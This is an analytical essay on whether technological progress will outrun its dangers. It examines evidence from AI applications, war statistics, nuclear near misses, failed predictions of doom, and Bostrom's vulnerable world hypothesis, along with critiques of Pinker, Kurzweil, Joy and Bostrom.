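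Their remedy is less convincing than their diagnosis. They say neuroscience has made large-scale cooperation a trainable skill, but they give no example of such training changing how governments behave. *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* (Danaylov, 2026) describes another piece of their evidence, John Calhoun's "Universe 25" experiment. Calhoun gave mice unlimited food and no predators, and their society collapsed after a population boom. Danaylov blames a lack of challenge and meaning, but the mice also became extremely crowded, so the experiment is weak evidence of how wealth affects people.

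### What benefits has AI already brought?

AI already appears to make some journeys safer. In November 2026, Fortune's article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo was judging its own product, but the difference is large. The distance is too short to say much about deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. Rare situations also remain a problem. That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

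AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, also from November 2026, reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, reports that in the first part of the 2026 season the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones. Officials can use the extra day to evacuate people, but the number of lives saved depends on whether they order evacuations and whether residents can leave.

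In a randomized trial in Sweden, researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer women will die, since some tumours would never have caused harm.

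All three systems do specialized jobs. They support the claim that AI can improve welfare, but none required a superintelligence, and their safety records are weak evidence of how safe one would be.

### Will the trend last, and will it reach everyone?

Exponential growth in the physical world eventually stops. Kurzweil uses the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied quickly until food and space ran short. But he argues that while each technology follows an S-shaped curve of slow growth, rapid growth and then a plateau, inventors switch to a new method when the old one stalls. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. These four switches make a fifth more believable, but they don't guarantee that it will arrive in time. The trend doesn't have to last forever to matter, only until machines can do most human work.

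A harder problem for Diamandis is that people also need houses, food and care, which cannot be copied like software. Quiggin (2026) republished a 2005 review of Kurzweil in *The Singularity has been postponed* that discusses how demand responds as computing gets cheaper. The benefit depends heavily on this response. If a household spends 5 per cent of its budget on computing and the price falls to zero, it saves only 5 per cent unless it finds valuable new uses for computers. This helps to explain how phones and internet access could spread so fast in a decade when progress on health and poverty slowed.

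Kurzweil says the cost of reading a person's genome has fallen by 99.997 per cent. But reading DNA is largely an information problem, unlike developing a medicine. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Diamandis's best reply is that AI and robots will do physical work and research, which would make almost everything cheaper. He has spoken of "triple-digit" economic growth, according to The James Altucher Show's *Peter Diamandis Warns of the Emotional Pandemic* (2026). Growth on that scale has not happened yet, and it would require machines far more capable than the three specialized systems.

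Low prices also don't determine who has power over a technology. The Kirkus review of *We Are as Gods* criticizes Diamandis and Kotler for not addressing who will control it. People may get AI for free while a few companies decide what it does, whom it serves and when to withdraw it. Competition and free software could weaken that control, but they would also make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities away from people most likely to misuse them.

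Prices fall for weapons as well as medicines. Diamandis and Kotler list cyber warfare and autonomous weapons among the modern equivalents of biblical miracles. Kurzweil has long accepted that the same trend brings danger closer. In his 2001 essay he recalled defending Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up some technologies, against a Nobel laureate. The laureate thought self-replicating nanomachines were a century away, and Kurzweil answered that, because progress was accelerating, that century's worth of advances would take 25 years. In 2024 he wrote that failing to manage the transition would put humanity's "very survival" in question, although he expects defences to improve along with the threats.

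## What can past survival and failed warnings tell us about catastrophe?

The main evidence for Kurzweil's hope that defences will keep up is that humanity has survived everything it has invented so far, despite generations of warnings. This record is reassuring only to the extent that it would be unlikely in a dangerous world. If long quiet periods are common even when the danger is serious, living through one is weak evidence of safety.

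### Is major war becoming less likely?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined, including war, murder, slavery and torture. He used the historian John Lewis Gaddis's phrase "the long peace" for the years since 1945, in which great powers and rich countries have almost stopped fighting one another. According to Human Progress' *Battle death rate is declining*, the worldwide rate of battle deaths peaked at 23 per 100,000 people in 1953 and had fallen by about 95 per cent by 2016.

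Pinker's critics mostly accept these figures but doubt that they show a lasting change. War deaths follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare, enormous events account for much of the total. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed the same pattern, with their average height unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would find long runs of tiny ones, and might conclude that giants did not exist until one appeared and raised the average sharply.

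Clauset finds that among wars with at least about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of x deaths is proportional to x<sup>−1.53</sup>. Wars above any given death toll in this range are therefore only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll.

Clauset then tested whether chance could have produced the long peace. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and he counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, an average of one every 2.7 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To simulate histories with no trend towards peace, he kept the wars' starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. Of these histories, 62 per cent included a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

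On the same model, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before chance became an implausible explanation. The wait would have been a few decades shorter if there had been no large wars at all, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine started one. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that the war killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked much further back, at 565 conflicts since Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60. Those that killed more than five million people were on average 93 years apart, and the gaps varied enormously. When they wrote, the world had gone sixty years without such a conflict. If these conflicts occur at random, a gap of at least that length would occur about half the time. This calculation supports their conclusion that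 the data are evidence neither for nor against a change. It doesn't support the stronger claim they sometimes make, that they have refuted the idea that the world has become more peaceful.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller distinguished how often countries start conflicts from how deadly those conflicts become. In a passage from *Only the Dead* that Zeringue (2019) reproduces, he admits that he had hoped to show that conflict was declining, but found that, overall, countries used force against one another increasingly often over the past two centuries. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his estimate that, leaving out the world wars, the typical rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half.

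Braumoeller also found no change in the tendency of small wars to grow into huge ones. He thinks wars escalate because leaders who do not want to lose take one apparently reasonable step after another. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives his estimate of a 13 per cent chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle, if people go on fighting 50 wars a century.

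These results do not prove that nothing has changed, because large wars are so few that a test can easily miss a moderate change. The economist Michael Spagat criticizes Braumoeller for treating the patterns of war before and after 1945 as identical because he failed to find a difference between them. Spagat also objects that Braumoeller extends the pattern to wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data. Other researchers have looked for dates when the whole pattern of war sizes shifted. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found shifts in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites further work that dates a possible change to 1950 or 1965. Clauset himself accepts that the causes of war may have changed, though not dramatically.

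Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measures war. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population, which gives a person's chance of dying in a war. Clauset prefers absolute numbers, because dividing by a fast-growing population makes almost any steady process look like a decline. He points out that more births in Canada would not make a war in Yemen less deadly. The share killed matters most for humanity's survival. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19 per cent of the people alive at the time, so extinction is far outside the range of the evidence.

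*Fooled by Belligerence* is Pinker's answer to an earlier essay by Taleb. Pinker describes the long peace as a fact about the past that needs an explanation, and denies that he ever offered it as a forecast. He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation because so much else changed at the same time. Countries cut conscription and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, conquest of territory almost disappeared, and rich democracies stopped making plans to fight one another. This argument is his best reply because it adds evidence that a count of wars leaves out.

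Some of that evidence now counts against him. Russia is trying to annex a large part of Ukraine, Latvia has brought back conscription, and NATO countries agreed in 2025 to raise their spending on defence and security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, though Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the total above 255,000. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) gives 188,000 for 2024.

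Most of the long decline in the rate of war deaths has not been reversed, even though the trend of the past few years is bad. Roughly 154,000 of the deaths in 2025 came from conflicts involving states, or about 1.9 per 100,000 people, a twelfth of the rate in 1953.

Pinker accepts that this doesn't rule out an enormous war. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes him as calling a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". In his reply to Taleb, he adds that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. He concludes that it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall, because no one can calculate an average for such a distribution.

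Cirillo and Taleb point out that no war can kill more people than are alive, so the average death toll must be finite. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, they estimate that the true average is about twice the average in the historical sample. Pinker objects that the few data points at the extreme end rarely follow a smooth curve, which makes such estimates unreliable. If he is right, the same data can't justify a low estimate either.

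### What does 81 years without nuclear war show?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − p)<sup>81</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, so the record gives fairly strong grounds for rejecting any higher annual risk, though it is much less useful for choosing among lower ones.

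| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Someone who in 1945 thought an annual risk of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent and one of 1 per cent equally likely should now favor the lower figure by about two to one. That is a modest shift, given that nuclear war over the next century is improbable at the lower risk but more likely than not at the higher. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 per cent would require nuclear peace from 1945 until about 2243, almost 300 years.

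The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, and Pinker thinks all-out nuclear war was more likely at the height of the Cold War than it has been since. A nuclear war might leave many survivors, so the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war must be lower than the annual risk of the war itself.

### How close were the near misses?

Near misses offer more evidence than a bare count of peaceful years. In 2014 Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a research institute in London, described 13 occasions since 1962 when someone came close to using nuclear weapons.

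On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubt Orlov's account.

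On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Its satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, and many people have credited him with saving the world. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, thinks Soviet leaders would probably have waited for other evidence before launching missiles.

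Historians also disagree about Able Archer, a NATO exercise held a few weeks later that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued that they had not.

These disputes affect the estimated risk more than the number of incidents does. Thirteen incidents in 64 years is about one every five years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, they added about 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of war, and the chance of getting through all 13 without one was 88 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, they added about 2 percentage points a year, and the chance of getting through them all was 25 per cent. Survival alone can't rule out the higher risk, because outcomes with a one-in-four chance happen fairly often.

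An optimist can fairly say that somebody caught the error every time. But if Orlov and Petrov's admirers are right, the safeguards might have failed with different people on duty, which would make this record less reassuring.

### Can survivors trust their own history?

People can study only histories in which someone survived. In their 2010 paper *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this observation selection effect can make catastrophes look rarer than they are.

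Suppose a huge catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 Earth-like planets, and intelligent life survives or later evolves on only a tenth of those struck. Observers then exist on 500 undisturbed planets and 50 damaged ones. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50 per cent. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and observers exist after it with probability Q, the share of observers who find it in their history is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). A deadlier catastrophe has a smaller Q, so the observers' history understates its probability more.

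This matters most for events that would leave almost nobody alive, such as a very large asteroid impact. Craters on the Moon provide a check, because they remain whether or not life on Earth survives. The distortion is probably much smaller for nuclear war, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew about them.

The importance of this effect is disputed. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not bias estimates of risk in the way its proponents claim. The example of the planets starts from a known rate of catastrophe, but people trying to discover the rate have further evidence in their own existence, which is more likely where catastrophes are rare. Philosophers disagree about when one's own existence can count as evidence.

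### The risk from nature

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the likely risk of extinction from natural causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated this limit in 2019, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been about 10 per cent. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. They also judged that selection effects were unlikely to have distorted this result.

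The bound covers unidentified natural hazards as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because any of them could have killed our ancestors. It does not cover technologies those ancestors never faced, because surviving before a technology existed is no evidence of how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.04 per cent of the 200,000 years, and engineered viruses and capable AI systems for much less.

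Some new technologies do have natural precedents. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees discussed the possibility that particle collider experiments might destroy the Earth. Physicists had good reason to think they would not, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at even higher energies for billions of years. There is no comparable natural evidence about the safety of a superintelligence.

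The natural bound also limits one of Pinker's arguments. Pinker notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and argues that technology has made the present uniquely safe, since people can now track asteroids and might push one off course. In 2022 NASA supported part of this argument by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit. But if the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, removing all of it would reduce the annual danger by less than that. A technology that created a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would more than cancel the benefit.

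### Why did earlier warnings fail?

A predicted disaster may not happen because the danger was imaginary, because people acted on the warning, or because something else removed the danger. It may also be late. Each explanation has different implications for the next warning.

Pinker's main example of an imaginary danger is the Y2K bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. Organizations spent about $100 billion on repairs, and afterwards the repairers took credit for preventing a disaster. Pinker rejects their claim because many countries and small businesses did not prepare and had no trouble either.

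That comparison is good but imperfect evidence, because places that prepared less were often less reliant on computers, and many of them used software that its makers had already corrected. Some of the remaining faults did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was real, and the repairs probably prevented many similar failures, but the predicted collapse of civilization was never likely.

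Warnings about overpopulation failed for another reason. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed far fewer, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did then. Plant breeders had developed wheat and rice that produced much more grain, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. One of those breeders, Norman Borlaug, had begun his work on wheat in the 1940s, so Ehrlich's book did not prompt it. The danger of hunger was real, but Ehrlich treated farming as fixed when it was changing quickly.

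Ehrlich's dispute with the economist Julian Simon led to a bet. Simon argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, find more or invent a substitute. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay any increase in their inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

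Simon was also lucky. Katherine Kiel and colleagues calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about six in ten of the ten-year periods since 1900. The bet is also a poor guide to existential risk, because a rising price gives thousands of people a reason to deal with a shortage before it becomes a disaster, and the chance of an accidental nuclear war has no market price to create that incentive.

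Pinker also mentions experts who thought a nuclear terrorist attack very probable by 1990, then by 2000, 2005 and 2010. He complains that such people can always reply "Just you wait!", so no evidence can prove them wrong. This is a fair criticism of warnings without dates, though it does not show that the danger is small. Forecasters can answer this criticism by saying in advance what would count as a mistake.

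Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with effects like those of an attack. Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 at stake.

COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties in 2020, so the result depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or spread naturally from animals. The two men had not settled the bet when they discussed it in the *New Statesman* in 2021. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from.

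A win for Rees would show that a biological accident can kill millions, but a win for Pinker would show much less. Eighteen years without such an event are compatible with an annual risk as high as 15 per cent, by the method used in the nuclear example. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 may be an earlier case of such an accident. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

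These failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, especially when the forecaster assumes that nobody will adapt. They are weaker evidence that dangers are small. Several of the warnings concerned gradual problems that left time to adapt. And because extinction would leave nobody to check the record, anyone who does check it will find that every prediction of extinction has been wrong.

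### Does talk of doom do harm?

Pinker thinks false alarms can cause catastrophes. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was actually well ahead, and by late 1961 its satellites had found only a handful of long-range Soviet missiles. In 2003 the American government justified invading Iraq partly by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons, which he was not. Pinker adds that nuclear powers won't rule out striking first, partly because they want the option of using their weapons against other feared threats, such as biological and cyber attacks.

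In both of his historical cases, leaders feared a particular enemy and armed or attacked in response. A warning that a technology endangers everyone gives less reason to attack anybody, but such a warning could still do similar damage if governments conclude they must develop the technology before their rivals.

Ehrlich's failed prediction may be a better example of the harm Pinker has in mind. Fear of overpopulation helped justify coercive birth control, and in 1976 India's government sterilized more than six million men, many under pressure or by force. People who believe a catastrophe is certain may accept measures they would otherwise find intolerable.

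Pinker's greatest worry is fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley in four English-speaking countries. Among people who expected their way of life to end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. But the survey also found that 78 per cent of the whole sample agreed that people needed to transform their way of life to create a better future, compared with 48 per cent who agreed with the statement about looking after themselves, so many people must have agreed with both. The survey can't show whether gloomy predictions cause resignation, because people who already feel resigned may find such predictions easier to believe.

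Some frightening warnings have led to action. Organizations responded to warnings about Y2K by repairing their computers. In 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that he had to do everything possible to prevent a nuclear war. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles. The film was at most a small part of the reason, but it had not made him give up on preventing nuclear war.

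The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres, published a long critique of Pinker's chapter on existential threats. Torres argued that researchers already treat these threats as problems to solve, as Pinker recommends, and that Pinker confuses specialist research with frightening the public. Torres also accused Pinker of misrepresenting writers he quoted. The mathematician Olle Häggström made a related criticism in a 2018 essay on AI. He defended a rational optimism that combines an accurate view of the dangers with the belief that people can do something about them, and he thought that playing down AI risk did not meet this standard.

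Pinker answered Torres in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He said he had used the disputed quotations for their apt phrasing, without claiming that the people he quoted agreed with him. One of them, Eric Zencey, had written that apocalyptic thinking is seductive because it gives people's lives historical importance. Zencey told Pinker that this does not make such thinking wrong. Pinker agreed but replied that it is still seductive. He called the threat from AI completely hypothetical, and said he does worry about climate change and nuclear war, and also about economic stagnation and authoritarian populism.

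The letter deals reasonably well with the quotations, but they have little bearing on how dangerous the world is. It does not answer Torres's point that studying a danger differs from despairing of it. Pinker's stronger argument is that people have limited money and attention, so a long list of exotic threats may distract them from the serious ones. Governments do have to choose between threats, but Pinker distrusts estimates of very rare events, and he needs such judgements to put nuclear war on his list of serious threats and leave AI off it.

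## Does new technology help attackers more than defenders?

Some dangers have no record to study because the technology behind them is new or does not exist yet. People can still ask whether such a technology would help those who want to cause harm more than those who want to prevent it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would all favor destruction.

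A nuclear weapon needs rare materials and large facilities, which in practice only governments have had. Joy expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them. He also feared self-replication, because an engineered virus or a machine that copies itself can spread from a single release, unlike a bomb, which explodes once.

Joy did not believe that defences would save anyone. Ronald Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles would at best have let a few per cent through, enough to destroy many cities. An artificial immune system made of tiny machines might malfunction and attack living things. Joy therefore wanted people to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons because they are expensive to invent but cheap for others to copy. The Soviet Union signed the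 treaty that followed and secretly broke it. Joy admitted that checking compliance would mean inspecting private companies on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that new technologies are dangerous but opposed broad bans on them. He argued that nobody could stop nanotechnology, because it results from thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller. He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred narrow limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

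Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences keep up. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Programmers responded with antivirus software and other protections, and Kurzweil put the remaining damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. Critics pointed out that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He thought this strengthened his case, because people release viruses freely and defend against them casually when they seem harmless, but would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) he again said that defences had "kept pace with the dangers". In the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he called the contest a race to which "there is no alternative".

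Kurzweil has been right about software so far. Joy thought the breakthrough to machines that assemble things atom by atom was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not come after 26. However, the analogy with computer viruses is weak on the most important point, which is how defenders can respond to an attack. A company can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a copy, and a software fix can reach millions of machines within hours at almost no cost, but doctors can do neither for people. The intense response that Kurzweil expects would also probably begin after the first attack, which is too late if that attack kills a large share of humanity. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", an estimate Joy did not find encouraging.

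### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nearly two decades later, Bostrom turned this kind of worry into a general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

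Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to convince them he would have had to tell them the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the banned researchers would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, and some people would have hidden them. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this story, humanity survives by abandoning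 its cities and living without electricity under constant surveillance, with summary execution for anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. Szilard could not have known in 1933 that nuclear weapons would turn out to be harder to make than they are in this story.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. A disaster of that size could fall far short of extinction. He set the threshold there because he thinks one would already justify drastic measures.

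The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every serious crime before it happens. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

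Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could devastate a world like this.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy destruction (type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from common materials |
| Dangerous incentives for the powerful (type 2a) | States that can devastate civilization have strong reasons to do it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
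| Many small harms (type 2b) | Huge numbers of people gain from actions that do little damage singly and devastating damage together | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Hidden hazard (type 0) | Well-meaning people use a technology after ordinary checks, and it proves devastating | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

Experts can miss a serious hazard, as an American nuclear bomb test showed in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

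### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers stopping technological development but rejects it, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He also considers changing people's motives, but estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization, and it might be one or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step across a range of three to six steps, halving the number of people covers only about a third of one step, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

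That leaves two remedies that Bostrom thinks could work in general. One is preventive policing, which would let states intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound. AI systems look for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

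A global authority strong enough to enforce its decisions could deal with dangers from states, for example by ordering every country to dismantle a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first. Some dangers would need both global governance and domestic surveillance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

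Bostrom argues that waiting until the danger is obvious before building a surveillance system may not work. The system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that a later government would only have to turn on.

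### Does the argument hold?

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no probability, which is a serious gap because he also says that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. A reader who puts the probability at 1 per cent should accept very different sacrifices from one who puts it at 50 per cent, and the paper gives little help in choosing between these figures.

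The economist Robin Hanson, in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks for a data series showing that guns, poisons, germs or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. People often claim this, but he has yet to see such data for any of them. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy, as lawyers say it leads to bad law. His request for data is reasonable, since a gradual rise in the power of small groups should be measurable. But a sudden discovery would produce no trend beforehand, just as statistics on explosives up to 1938 contained no sign of the atomic bomb.

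Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a rough idea of how much comfort people should take from never having drawn a black ball. Suppose someone starts with no idea what share of the balls is black and then sees a long run without one. The chance that the next ball is black is tiny, but the chance that another run of the same length contains at least one is about a half. If Kurzweil is right that invention is accelerating, humanity will complete that second run much faster than the first. But the calculation treats inventions as random draws, whereas scientists can often tell in advance which lines of research look dangerous.

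Nielsen thinks intuition explains much of the disagreement. He asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. In his experience, people who expect such recipes worry about existential risk, while the rest dismiss it. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of what may be hidden in nature. He adds that whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what came before it. A missile that would otherwise be unstoppable is less dangerous if an effective shield already exists, and a virus is less dangerous if the population is already immune. This means the balls in Bostrom's urn of inventions have no fixed colour, and Bostrom accepts that his metaphor needs adjusting.

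The premise about motives is stronger. Suppose that in any year one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. If 1,000 people have access to the weapon, the chance that at least one uses it that year is 0.1 per cent. If a million people have access, it is 63 per cent. The spread of the capability therefore matters far more than small changes in human nature. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, shows that such people exist and can organize. It also shows how much the difficulty of making and using these weapons protects everyone. The cult had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Bostrom's argument concerns a technology that would remove this difficulty.

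The remedy is the weakest part of the argument. If one person in a million is planning mass destruction, the world has about 8,000 plotters. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse 8 million people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that, after losing a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for each real plotter. Even to meet that standard, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

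Despotism is a greater danger than mistakes. Universal surveillance would help a despotic government crush any rebellion, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands would have no rivals to show that a better system was possible. Bostrom's own definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny, so his remedy could cause the kind of disaster that people might adopt it to prevent. He acknowledges most of these problems and leaves the overall judgement open. He proposes some protections, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the data. He also notes that stronger control at home may make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on governments that could tax and conscript effectively.

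The hypothesis is therefore more useful as a warning than as a case for the freedom tag. It shows that good institutions of the present kind might not be enough. That depends heavily on whether cheaper and less oppressive defences can keep up with new threats.

### How the balance shifts

Military theorists use the term "offence–defence balance" for the relative ease of attack and defence. They usually measure it by how much an attacker must spend to overcome defences of a given cost. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat defences that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender.

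Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this ratio can change merely because both sides invest more. Their clearest example is a search for flaws in software. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws the defender has missed. Suppose the program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and each side's finds are random. On average, the defender will have missed a share (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds, so the attacker will have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws.

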